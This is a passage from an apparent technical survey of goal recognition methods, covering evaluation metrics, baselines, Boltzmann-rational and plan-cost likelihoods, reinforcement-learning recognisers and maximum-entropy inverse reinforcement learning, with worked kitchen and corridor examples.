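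One way to measure earliness is the *convergence point*, the fraction of a sequence after which the recogniser predicts the right goal through to the end. Lower scores are better. Min, Baikadi and colleagues (2016) show in *A Generalized Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Player Goal Recognition* that the usual calculation can favour the worse recogniser, because it drops sequences where the final prediction is wrong. Suppose two recognisers are tested on the same two sequences of three actions each. Recogniser A is right throughout the first and wrong throughout the second. Recogniser B is right throughout the first and from the second action onwards in the second, so B is better. The usual calculation gives A a score of 1/3 and B a score of 1/2. Min and colleagues instead count a failed three-action sequence as 4/3, which raises A's score to 0.83 and leaves B's at 0.5.

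The correction changed the conclusions about real players. In an educational game with seven goals, a model built from hand-written logical rules seemed to settle slightly earlier than a neural network, after 31% of the actions compared with 33%. But the rules ended on the right goal in only 49% of sequences, compared with 71% for the network. With failures included, the network had the better (lower) score, 53% compared with 68% for the rules.

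### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The methods must choose from the same goals, and the similarity of those goals matters as much as their number. Amado and colleagues deliberately placed candidate goals close together instead of in different corners of a grid. By contrast, adding a few far-fetched goals lowers the chance score but hardly makes the task harder.

The new method and the uniform baseline must also use the same prior. In one test, Gusmão and colleagues more than doubled accuracy by estimating the prior, without changing the action model. If the new method's prior favours nearby goals while the uniform model treats all goals as equally likely beforehand, the difference in priors alone could account for the gain. Gaurav and Ziebart avoided this by using the same distance prior for both ways of training their model.

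Demonstrations are harder to equalise, since not every method uses them. Elhadad and colleagues trained on seven recordings per goal in a grid world and tested on three others, while the rival method learned from the environment's rewards. Such a test compares the combined effects of method and data. To find out what the method contributes, researchers can give the same recordings to every method that can use them, for example to set the planner's beta or the size of the uniform model's allowance for slips.

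The test recordings must be new, and whether they must also come from new people depends on where the model will be used. If a researcher trains a model on 18 of 20 recordings of one woman making tea and tests it on the other two, it can score well by learning her habits. This test suits a robot that will stay in her kitchen. For a robot that has to work in a stranger's home, the researcher must split the data by person, so that nobody appears in both training and testing. Gaurav and Ziebart's pointing task came close to this second test, with 18 people reaching for targets in positions that were not in the training data. In their household activities experiment, they held out a tenth of the recordings of each activity, which does not by itself keep the people separate.

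### Baselines above the floor

Beating the uniform posterior shows only that a method has some information about the goal. That information might come from the prior, the person's position or a simple count of past actions, and stronger baselines test for these possibilities.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a method must add to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal frequency | How often each goal occurs | Evidence from the actions |
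| Nearest goal | The person's present position | Evidence beyond distance |
| Goal-conditioned Markov model | Counts of what people did in each state under each goal | Something that counting misses, such as how to act in a new state |
| Classifier, such as logistic regression | Demonstrations labelled with goals | A useful model of how people act |
| Rational planner | The effects and costs of actions | Knowledge of how people depart from good plans |

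In some data, always guessing the most common goal is a much harder baseline to beat than guessing uniformly. In the seven-goal game of Min and colleagues, a uniform guess would be right 14% of the time, while the most common goal made up 27% of the total.

The Markov model in the table is a tidier version of the learned frequencies in the kitchen. Gaurav and Ziebart give the formula for next states, and for actions it becomes:

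P(action | state, goal) = (count of the action in that state under that goal + α) / (count of the state under that goal + α × number of actions)

The constant α prevents likelihoods of zero. With α = 1, the likelihood of starting at the cupboard is 13/24 for medicine (12 of 20 visits) and 3/24 for tea (2 of 20 visits). The posterior for medicine falls from 86% to 81%. Any method that learns a reward or trains a neural network from those 40 visits should at least match this calculation, which takes a few lines of code.

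A large language model is another possible baseline, since it may be able to predict how people make tea without seeing demonstrations from this kitchen. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests models this way.

### Uncertain gains and unhelpful ones

If a recogniser is right on 30 of 40 visits, its accuracy is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. Results from learned models also vary because retraining the same program from a different random start can change its answers. Elhadad and colleagues therefore averaged over ten runs and calculated 95% intervals. In one of their two-goal tests, two methods had mean F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.80, with standard deviations above 0.3, so this test is no reason to prefer either method.

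Repeated training cannot show how much the results depend on who took part. Lane describes *bootstrapping*, in which the researcher draws many new datasets with replacement from the original one and recalculates the score each time. If the 40 visits come from only four people, the researcher should redraw people instead of visits, because one person's visits resemble each other. This will often give a much wider interval than redrawing visits, and with four people the interval will be very rough.

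A gain in prediction may make no difference to the person. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that someone who trusts a calibrated probability can minimise the expected loss from mistakes by acting whenever the probability passes a threshold. If needlessly bringing the pill box is as bad as failing to bring it, the threshold is 50%. The robot then brings the box at both 60% and 86%, so the improvement from 0.51 to 0.15 nats doesn't change what it does. If bringing the box needlessly is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and the robot brings it only with the learned model's 86%. Whether the person is better off then depends on things that prediction scores don't measure, such as how much time the robot saves them and whether they wanted help.

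## Likelihoods that assume the agent acts rationally

Models that assume an agent acts rationally need no demonstrations, because they derive the likelihood of each action from how much it helps the agent reach a goal. For example, walking towards the kettle helps someone who wants tea, while walking away from it wastes time. A program can calculate both effects from a map of the kitchen, even if it has never observed that person making tea.

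### The Boltzmann policy

The calculation starts from Q_g(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing well towards goal g. A planner derives it from the transition model and the rewards. A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest value. People often don't, so the usual model is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

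P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / the sum of exp(β Q_g(s, a′)) over all available actions a′

The parameter β (beta) sets how strongly an action's value affects the agent's choice. When β is zero, the policy is the all-actions model. When β is very large, the agent almost always takes the best action, or chooses among the best with equal probability if several tie.

Suppose the person stands midway between the kettle on the left and the pill box on the right, and can step either way. If the goal is tea, a step left is worth 1 more than a step right. If it is medicine, the reverse holds. A step left has a likelihood of 1/(1 + e^−β) under tea and 1/(1 + e^β) under medicine. These likelihoods add up to one, so with equal priors the posterior probability of tea after a step left is also 1/(1 + e^−β).

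| β | Probability of tea after one step left | Log loss if the goal is tea | Log loss if the goal is medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

At β = 2, a second step left raises the probability of tea to 98%, while a step right instead returns it to 50%. No action has a likelihood of zero, so opening the wrong box doesn't permanently rule out a goal.

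A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the units of reward, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the reward. A modeller who counts lost time in seconds instead of minutes needs a β sixty times smaller. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws on earlier work to interpret β psychologically. In this interpretation, the Boltzmann policy is the best one for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can make only a limited effort, set by β, to find out which are good.

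Like the goal-serving model, the formula is sensitive to how finely the modeller divides up the actions. Someone who wants tea might be able to fill the kettle or open the pill box, with the pill box worth 1 less. At β = 2, the formula predicts that they open the pill box 12% of the time, or 49% if the modeller lists its seven lids as separate actions.

### Inverse planning in a maze

Baker and colleagues used the Boltzmann policy to model how people infer goals. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a small maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused partway. In some mazes, a solid wall blocked the direct way to goal B. In others, the wall had a gap that a dot heading for B could have used as a short cut. People gave B a lower probability when the dot went around a wall with a gap than when it took the same path around a solid wall.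 The model explains this difference because going around is efficient for B only if there is no gap, so the same steps have a lower likelihood under B when there is one.

The basic model, with one fixed goal, had a correlation of 0.82 with people's average ratings. Letting the goal change occasionally raised it to 0.97. A simple rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96, so on most paths planning added very little. The rule failed where the latest move fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path could distinguish them.

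The best-fitting β depended on the model's other assumptions. It was 0.5 for the model with one fixed goal, which could explain a detour only as noise, and 2 for the model with changing goals. In a later experiment with more orderly paths, the best-fitting β was 5 for a model that allowed intermediate stops. A modeller therefore can't reuse β from one study in another, even when the costs are in the same units.

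### Comparing two plans

Calculating Q for every state is slow when there are many states. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, avoided it by comparing the costs of two whole plans for each goal. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the right order, and the other is the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the cost of the first minus the cost of the second, then

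P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Suppose the person fills the kettle. The shortest plan for making tea with the kettle takes five actions, and boiling the water in a pan instead takes seven, so Δ is −2. For medicine, the shortest plan takes three actions, and the shortest one that also includes filling the kettle takes four, so Δ is 1. With β = 1, the likelihood of filling the kettle is 0.88 if the goal is tea and 0.27 if it is medicine. With equal priors, the probability that the goal is tea is then 77%.

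The method calls an ordinary planning program twice per goal and needs no plan library. It also handles actions the observer did not see, because the planner fills the gaps. However, it assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that both the agent and the observer know the starting situation completely. Someone also has to specify what every action requires and does.

### When the agent wanders

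If a person walks in circles, an observer should become less sure where they are going. Masters and Sardina (2019) proved in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that Ramírez and Geffner's formula instead raises the probability of the leading goal when the wasted effort is the same for every goal.

The cause is the 1 in the denominator. Suppose Δ is 0 for tea and 1 for medicine, and β is 1. The scores are 0.5 and 0.27, which makes tea 65% likely. If the person then wastes five steps, Δ becomes 5 for tea and 6 for medicine. Both scores fall below 0.01, but the probability of tea rises to 73%. This is because the 1 reduces the higher score by a larger proportion than the lower one when the exponentials are small, but barely affects either score when they are large.

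Masters and Sardina removed the 1, so the score is exp(−βΔ), and let β fall as the agent's behaviour gets less efficient. For each goal, they divide the cost of the lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations. The largest of these ratios is their *rationality measure*. It equals 1 if the behaviour is perfectly efficient for at least one goal and falls towards zero as the behaviour becomes more wasteful for all of them. They set β to this measure raised to a power γ, which the modeller chooses. In the example, if the lowest-cost tea plan takes ten steps, the five wasted steps lower the measure from 1 to 0.67. With γ = 2, β falls to 0.44, and the probability of tea falls from 73% to 61%.

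In one test on a grid with three goals, Masters and Sardina had an agent walk straight towards one goal and then walk in loops. With β fixed at 0.1, the original formula gave the leading goal a probability of 42% before the loops and 48% by the tenth visit to the same square. Under the corrected formula, the probability fell from 98% to 34%, close to the one third that a uniform posterior would give. With equal priors, the correction changes how sure the observer is but never which goal comes first. This matters to a helper that waits until its confidence reaches a threshold before acting.

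The rationality measure, unlike the posterior, can also hint that the true goal is missing from the list. If the person has come to water a plant, the measure falls because carrying a watering can about is wasteful when the goal is tea or medicine. The measure would also fall if the person were confused or simply liked the longer way round, so the helper can't infer the cause from the drop alone, but it has a good reason to ask.

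### Policies trained by reward

Writing down the effects of every action requires an expert, and running a planner takes time while the person is already acting. Amado and colleagues replaced both with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Their method, GRAQL, trains once for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and produces a table of estimated Q-values for each goal.

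GRAQL replaces the planner but still assumes that the agent acts rationally. The program learns to reach the goal by practising, without any recordings of the observed agent. Its policies therefore describe what works in the simulated kitchen, which may differ from what this person does there. Similarly, a program rewarded only for arriving at the grocery store will never learn that somebody prefers to walk through the park.

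To compare the observed actions with each table, Amado and colleagues tried three measures:

- *MaxUtil* adds up the Q-values of the observed actions.
- *KL-divergence* turns the Q-values into a policy and measures how far it is from one that always takes the observed actions.
- *Divergence Point* finds how long the sequence goes on before the policy gives an observed action a probability of 0.1 or less.

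They tested GRAQL on block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and grid navigation, with four similar goals per problem. When the recogniser saw a random 10% of the steps, the KL measure had F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with 0.39 to 0.59 for the method of Ramírez and Geffner. The older method found the true goal in at least nine problems out of ten, but ranked it equal with other goals. Its precision in block stacking was 0.25, the same as returning all four goals every time.

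No measure was best in every test. In block stacking with half the steps visible, adding two wasted moves and the two moves needed to undo them lowered the KL measure's F1 score from 1.00 to 0.40, while MaxUtil's dropped only to 0.90. In grid navigation with wasted moves, the method of Ramírez and Geffner had the best average. A planning program generated all the test sequences, so the observed agents were efficient apart from the inserted moves, and the results provide little evidence about people.

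A table of Q-values needs an entry for every state and action, which is impossible for camera images or the smooth movements of an arm. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* introduces DRACO, which instead trains two neural networks per goal. The actor network chooses actions, and the critic network guides the actor's training by estimating how good each state is. The reward is again for getting near the goal. To compare a policy with the observations, DRACO can use a version of the *Wasserstein distance*, which in general measures the work needed to turn one probability distribution into another. At each observed step, the program draws an action from the policy and measures how far it is from the action the agent took. It then averages these distances. DRACO can instead use the Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the observed action and the policy's average action.

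With a simulated robot arm, DRACO did as well as GRAQL or better, and it trained in 14 minutes on average, compared with more than 18 hours for GRAQL. In grid worlds, every method scored perfectly once half the steps were visible. With only 10% visible, the results were mixed, although the paper claims that DRACO dominates. DRACO's F1 score was 1.00 against 0.67 for Ramírez and Geffner's method on one layout with two goals, but 0.60 against 0.87 on a layout with lava to avoid. The observed agents were again programs, trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

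Neither GRAQL nor DRACO calculates the probability of the observed sequence in the way Bayes' rule requires. GRAQL returns the goal with the smallest distance, and DRACO converts distances into probabilities with a formula that gives smaller distances higher probabilities. The paper treats DRACO's wider gap between the two most probable goals as an advantage. But a wide gap is an advantage only if the probabilities are calibrated, and measuring the gap doesn't test whether they are.

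Both methods have to train in a simulator, and train again for each new goal. DRACO's policies don't have to be optimal, though. The policy for tea only has to resemble the way the agent makes tea more than the way it takes medicine.

### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

The Boltzmann model assumes that an agent knows the value of every option and that its only mistake is sometimes picking a worse one. People more often go wrong because they haven't thought far enough ahead, for instance when someone sits down to a bowl of cereal and has to get up again for a spoon.

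Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled an agent that searches for a plan until it has examined a randomly chosen number of states. It then carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer's program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observation, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened. The posterior probability of a goal is the share of the total weight on guesses with that goal.

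Sequential Inverse Plan Search was tested in a maze where an agent needs keys to open doors and reach one of three gems, and each key works only once. An agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead can use up a key and make its goal unreachable. The method of Ramírez and Geffner can't handle such failures, because it assumes that the agent can always reach its goal. In one of the paths, the agent picks up a key, heads for a door and then turns back for a second key. At that point people concluded that it wanted the blue gem, and Sequential Inverse Plan Search gave the same answer. A Boltzmann model still rated the yellow gem most likely, because it treats backtracking as ordinary noise. Over ten paths, the correlation with the average judgement of eight people was 0.89 for Sequential Inverse Plan Search and 0.51 for the Boltzmann model.

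The gain in accuracy was less clear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their program with a Boltzmann model that had an unfair advantage, because it was given in advance the states the agent would visit. Three quarters of the way through the maze paths, this model ranked the true gem first in 80% of cases and the new program did so in 74%. Without that advantage, the Boltzmann model needed almost an hour of preparation, compared with about three seconds for the new program, and did no better than chance. At the same point in maze paths from five real people, the new program was right 79% of the time.

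### How people infer goals from puzzle moves

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, tested the same idea with 95 people and the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Participants first solved the puzzles themselves, then watched a player make a few moves and judged which of two places the box was meant for. The researchers compared likelihoods from an *offline* planner, which works out the whole solution before moving, with those from an *online* planner, which looks ahead, moves and looks again. They ran the online planner 100 times per goal and counted how often it made the observed move.

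The online likelihoods fitted people's judgements much better than the offline ones, partly because of the choice of puzzles. In two of the three types, the researchers had designed the moves to be equally efficient for both goals, so the offline method couldn't distinguish between them. Under the online method, those moves still gave some evidence about the goal, because a player who hasn't worked out the full solution doesn't choose equally among moves that turn out to be equally good.

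Other cues mattered less. Before seeing any move, people leaned towards the easier goal, and a simple prior based on solution length had a correlation of 0.91 with their guesses. When one goal was easy, people gave it a probability of 86% if the player moved quickly and 75% if the player paused for a long time. However, adding thinking time to the model did not improve it overall.

Most of this evidence concerns what observers believe a person wants, but a helper needs to know what the person actually wants. Observers can be wrong about this if they share a mistaken idea of how people act. In the Sokoban study, participants also solved puzzles themselves. In the puzzles where the two goals called for different moves, 88% of participants made the expected move, and the online planner predicted 82%. The planner was less accurate about when people give up. People took about 15 steps to decide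 that a puzzle was impossible, and the planner took 36.

### New layouts and old habits

The main advantage of assuming rationality is that it lets us predict behaviour in places where nobody has watched the agent. If someone moves the kettle to the other side of the room, the planner needs only the new map. Baker and colleagues tested this by showing 23 people a few paths to a goal and asking which way the agent would go from a new starting point. Predictions from the model that allowed intermediate stops had a correlation of 0.96 with people's answers. GRAQL and DRACO lose some of this advantage because they need retraining in the altered room.

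Rational planning can also explain some preferences that look like habits, such as filling the kettle before opening the cupboard. If every order of the steps takes the same time, a planner with a large β chooses equally among the useful actions, so the posterior for medicine after the person opens the cupboard first is 60%, as in the goal-serving model. But a person who fills the kettle first can fetch the cup while it boils. If this saves a minute and β is 2 per minute, the likelihood of a tea-maker starting at the cupboard falls from 33% to 11%, ignoring slips. The posterior for medicine then rises to 82% without any demonstrations, close to the 86% from the learned frequencies.

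A planner cannot predict a habit that is unrelated to the goal. Suppose the person in the middle of the kitchen always goes left first, whatever they have come for, because that is where they put down their keys. Their steps are then no evidence about the goal, but at β = 2 the model still assigns tea a probability of 88% after one step and 99.8% after three. If tea and medicine are equally common goals, the model's average log loss after the first step is 1.13 nats, compared with 0.69 for the all-actions model. A larger β increases this loss.

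*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) identifies this as a general weakness of Boltzmann rationality, which allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. The model treats each odd action as an independent mistake, so when a person does the same odd thing every day, each repetition counts as if it were new evidence. The paper instead proposes a probability distribution over whole policies, which makes it possible to learn a person's particular habits during a task.

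Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, cite extensive evidence that people often act out of habit, and conclude that it would be a mistake to interpret everything they do as rational planning. Observers also seem to draw on familiar behaviour. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two targets, often by a curved path. They quickly recognised the target even on some very inefficient paths. Goal recognisers that assume rationality, including those of Ramírez and Geffner and of Masters and Sardina, explained 39% of the variation in response times. Adding a library of the paths that people saw during the experiment raised this to 69%, though the paper tested the idea on only one task.

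A model doesn't have to describe a person's errors perfectly to be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) studied how to infer rewards from simulated people with known biases. Assuming Boltzmann rationality when the person was short-sighted, for example, led to very poor inferences. Assuming the right kind of error but the wrong strength often led to much better ones. A modeller could therefore gain a lot from knowing that someone plans only a step ahead or always goes left first, but has to watch the person to find out.

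## Learning a reward from demonstrations and turning it into goal probabilities

A rational planner is only as good as its cost function, which the modeller usually has to guess. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the cost function from demonstrations.

Suppose two corridors of equal length lead to room A, one lit and one dark, and only the dark one also leads to room B. A planner that counts steps treats both routes to A as equally good. If a person enters the dark corridor, the likelihood of that choice is 1/2 under A and 1 under B, so with equal priors the probability of B is 67%. But many people avoid dark corridors when they have a choice. If the person took the lit corridor on 44 of 50 recorded trips to A and the dark one on the other 6, entering the dark corridor should count as stronger evidence for B.

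### Rewards made of features

The modeller first chooses *features*, which are measurable properties of a route that might matter to the person. Here they could be the number of steps and of dark corridors. The reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, and the program learns the weights. This takes far less data than learning a separate reward for every state. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) described taxi routes through a network of over 300,000 road segments with only 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns.

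The earliest methods looked for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Since many rewards do, including zero everywhere, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* adds a rule for choosing between them. In each state, the program calculates how much worse the second-best action is than the demonstrated one. It then picks the reward that maximises the sum of these gaps minus a penalty for large rewards. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) give the formulas in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*. This method works badly for the 50 trips. If both corridors are optimal ways to reach A, they must be equally good, so darkness can't make a corridor worse, and the reward can't account for the split of 44 trips to 6.

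In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) tried to match the demonstrator's *feature expectations*, the average total of each feature, rather than recover the true reward. If a policy averages the same number of dark corridors and steps as the person, it earns the same average reward, whatever the person's true weights are. Their program looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is small. Finally, it mixes the policies. For the 50 trips, the mixture would choose at random before each trip, taking the lit corridor with 88% probability and the dark one with 12%.

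### What the entropy principle adds

Matching averages is enough for a robot that only has to perform as well as the demonstrator. But prediction requires a probability for each path, and different sets of path probabilities often give the same averages.

Suppose the route to A has two junctions in a row, each with a lit and a dark corridor, and the person passes through one dark corridor per trip on average. They might take two dark corridors on half of their trips and none on the others, in which case a lit first corridor is always followed by a lit second one. They could also take exactly one dark corridor on every trip, and then a lit first corridor is always followed by a dark second one. Both patterns match the average, so the average alone is not evidence for either prediction.

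Ziebart and colleagues settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrated averages, they take the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out. In the example, each of the four paths gets 25%, so the first corridor is no evidence about the second. When actions have certain outcomes, the general solution is

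P(path | goal) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from the start to the goal. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. Every possible path has some probability, so the model can accommodate a person who sometimes takes the worse route. By contrast, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes margin methods as highly effective when one reward function is clearly better than the alternatives.

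The formula resembles Boltzmann rationality applied to whole paths, but without the parameter β. The learned weights serve the same purpose, because they are larger for a person who chooses more consistently. The modeller therefore doesn't have to take a value of β from another study.

### Fitting the weights

The program finds the weights as follows:

1. Start with any weights, for example zero.
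2. Work backwards from the goal. Z is 1 at the goal. For an action, Z is exp(reward of the step) times the Z of the state it leads to, and for a state, Z is the sum over its actions. The probability of an action is its own Z divided by the Z of the state.
3. Work forwards from the start, using these probabilities to calculate how often the person would visit each state. This gives the expected total of each feature.
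4. Raise the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the model, and lower the weight of any that is less common. Return to step 2 until the totals match.

Steps 2 and 3 use dynamic programming to avoid listing every path. A route with ten two-way junctions in a row has 1,024 paths but only 20 corridors, and the program processes each corridor once in each direction.

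The table shows the calculation for the 50 trips to A. In each round, the program changes the weight by four times the difference between the recorded and expected shares of dark trips.

| Round | Weight of a dark corridor | Dark trips expected | Dark trips recorded | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 12% | −1.52 |
| 2 | −1.52 | 18% | 12% | −0.24 |
| 3 | −1.76 | 15% | 12% | −0.11 |
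| Eventually | −1.99 | 12% | 12% | 0 |

So a dark corridor reduces this person's reward by about 2. If each route has four steps and each step reduces the reward by 1, the lit route to A has a total reward of −4 and the dark one −6. The observer can infer only the difference from the 50 trips, because both routes have the same number of steps. To learn how much a step reduces the reward, the observer would need trips on which the person chose between routes of different lengths.

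The weights that match the features also make the recorded trips most probable. When each action has only one possible outcome, this probability has no lower peaks where the program could get stuck, so it can start from any weights. A modeller can also replace the weighted sum with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this loses the justification based on matching features and maximum entropy, but still seems to work well in practice.

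If the person had taken the lit corridor on all 50 trips, the weight of darkness would keep falling without limit, because no finite weight gives the dark route a probability of zero. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. Ziebart and colleagues point to a result that justifies a stronger penalty for features whose averages are less certain. The penalty keeps the dark route's probability away from zero, as the constant α does for counted frequencies.

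### From sums over paths to goal probabilities

An observer who wants to infer the goal has seen only the beginning of a path. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all complete paths that begin that way. Each of these has the reward so far plus the reward of some way of finishing, so exp(reward so far) is a common factor:

P(path so far | g) = exp(reward so far) × Z(now to g) / Z(start to g)

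Here Z(now to g) is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from the current state to goal g, and Z(start to g) is the same sum from the starting point. The backward pass has already computed both.

If all goals share the same weights, the reward so far is the same for every goal and cancels in Bayes' rule:

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × Z(now to g) / Z(start to g)

Rhinehart and Kitani write the same ratio as exp(V(now) − V(start)), where V is the logarithm of Z. −V is roughly the cost of reaching the goal, and is lower when there are several good routes. A goal therefore gains probability when the person has made more progress towards it than towards the others.

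When the person is at the entrance to the dark corridor, the calculation for A is

Z(now to A) / Z(start to A) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.12

Only one route leads to B and the person has taken it, so the ratio for B is 1, whatever the route costs. With equal priors, the probability of B is 1 / (1 + 0.12) = 89%. If both routes to A cost 4, the ratio for A is 0.5, and the probability of B is 67% as before.

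Counting would have given 89% too, since the person took the dark corridor on 12% of the trips to A. The reward becomes useful when something changes. If someone repairs the light, the modeller removes the darkness feature from that corridor, and the probability of B falls to 67% without any new recordings, while the counts would still give 89%.

Sharing the weights across goals also makes better use of the data, because trips to any destination can show how much the person dislikes the dark. The observer can even add a room C as a possible goal without any recorded trips to it. Ziebart and colleagues made this assumption for taxi drivers, whose road preferences probably depend little on where the passenger is going. The assumption is riskier in a home, where someone might walk through a dark corridor to fetch a tablet but not while carrying hot tea. If each goal has its own weights, the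 reward accumulated so far no longer cancels and has to stay in the formula.

When it does cancel, the posterior depends only on where the person started and where they are now, as long as they haven't already passed through one of the candidate goals. If they wander and come back to the start, every goal returns to its prior probability. This seems more sensible than the formula Masters and Sardina criticised, under which wandering could raise the probability of the leading goal. But the model also ignores informative detours. If the person goes to look at the pill box and comes back, the detour doesn't affect the posterior unless the state records that they looked.

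Loops also cause a practical problem because they make the number of paths infinite. If every junction offers two ways on, the number of routes doubles with each step, and Z is finite only if the reward for each step is below −ln 2, about −0.69. Ziebart and colleagues warn that Z can diverge even when every reward is negative. They avoided most loops in training by considering only a smaller set of reasonably good routes.

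Gaurav and Ziebart train their model to predict goals instead of paths, so they adjust the weights differently. For each candidate goal, their program takes the features of the observed path and its expected continuation to that goal, then subtracts the features of an average complete path to that goal. It averages these differences using the goal posterior and changes the weights according to how far the true goal's difference is from the average. The new objective can have several peaks, so the program may stop at a poor one. Gaurav and Ziebart suggest starting from the ordinary weights, so that the result is no worse than those weights on the training data.

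### Equally likely paths and equally likely actions

Setting all the weights to zero makes all paths to the goal equally likely, which does not always make all actions equally likely. People often mistake the result for a uniform-action model.

In the corridor example, the two agree for trips to A because there is one path through each corridor. If the lit corridor opened into a hall with a table that the person could pass on either side, there would be three paths to A. Under zero weights, each path would have a probability of 1/3, including the one through the dark corridor. If the person instead chose equally at each junction, the dark corridor would have a probability of 1/2 and each side of the table 1/4. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with a road map that has the same three probabilities.

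| Model | Probability of the dark corridor if the goal is A | Probability of B after the person enters it |
|---|---|---|
| All paths to the goal equally likely | 1/3 | 75% |
| All actions that serve the goal equally likely | 1/2 | 67% |
| All available actions equally likely, whatever the goal | 1/2 | 50% |

The last row differs from the row above because the all-actions model also gives the dark corridor a probability of 1/2 when the goal is B. A model with zero weights can still infer goals, since it counts only paths that reach the goal. If a researcher uses it as the "uniform" baseline, the measured gain from learning will differ from the gain over a model that can't infer goals. For a given goal, assigning equal probability to each path gives the same result as assigning equal probability to each useful action only if, at every junction, each useful action leads to the same number of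 paths.

Ziebart and colleagues prefer the path version. A Boltzmann model that uses the value of the best continuation divides probability among the options at each junction, not among whole routes, so a route with many branches loses probability at each branch. The best route may then not be the most probable. This is called label bias, a term from research on labelling text.

But counting paths also makes the model rate the person as more likely to choose the lit corridor just because the modeller has drawn a table with two sides. On a finely divided map, an open room contains far more slightly different paths than a narrow corridor, so the model favours open rooms unless the learned costs compensate. The Boltzmann model has the opposite problem when the modeller splits one action into several.

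### When outcomes depend on chance

The path formula so far assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Ziebart and colleagues extended their formula to uncertain outcomes by multiplying exp(reward) by the probability of the transitions along the path. They presented this as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour, and it can fail badly when chance matters.

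Suppose the person can reach A by a lit corridor, at a cost of 4, or by a short cut across a wet floor. The short cut has a cost of 2 if they stay on their feet and 100 if they fall, and each is equally likely. The path formula gives the corridor a score of e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 and the short cut a score of ½e⁻² + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.068, so it predicts that the person will cross the wet floor 79% of the time. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the formula treats the agent as if it could choose to be lucky. Choosing an outcome that has a one-in-two chance adds ln 2 to the path's cost, however terrible the other outcome is. An observer using this model who saw the person avoid the wet floor would therefore take it as evidence that they aren't going to A.

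Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which entropy the model maximises. *Causal entropy* adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent could have known when choosing it. An agent can't base its choice on whether it is about to slip. The resulting policy, without discounting, is

Q(s, a) = reward(s, a) + the average of V over the possible next states

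V(s) = ln of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all available actions

P(a | s, goal) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The program now averages over chance before it takes the exponential. The short cut has a value of ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−100) = −51, compared with −4 for the lit corridor, so the probability of choosing it is practically zero. The program still fits the weights by matching features. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum would make the equations describe an ordinary planner that always takes the best action. When every outcome is certain, the causal version and the original give the same probabilities.

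The simple ratio of path sums no longer applies when outcomes are uncertain. If the person slips and slides towards A, the ratio would count the slide as evidence for A. The observer should instead multiply the probabilities of the person's actions, as in the first form of Bayes' rule, so that only their choices count as evidence.

Maximum causal entropy also has the smallest worst-case log loss among all ways of predicting the actions one at a time, if the transition model is right and the true behaviour has the demonstrated feature averages. This guarantee does not extend to inferring goals.

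### Continuous movement

A hand reaching across a table can be in infinitely many positions, so a program can't store a value for each. Gleave and Toyer describe two methods for large problems. Guided cost learning estimates the sums over paths from a sample, and adversarial IRL trains a policy against a classifier. Another solution is to restrict the model so that the sums have exact formulas.

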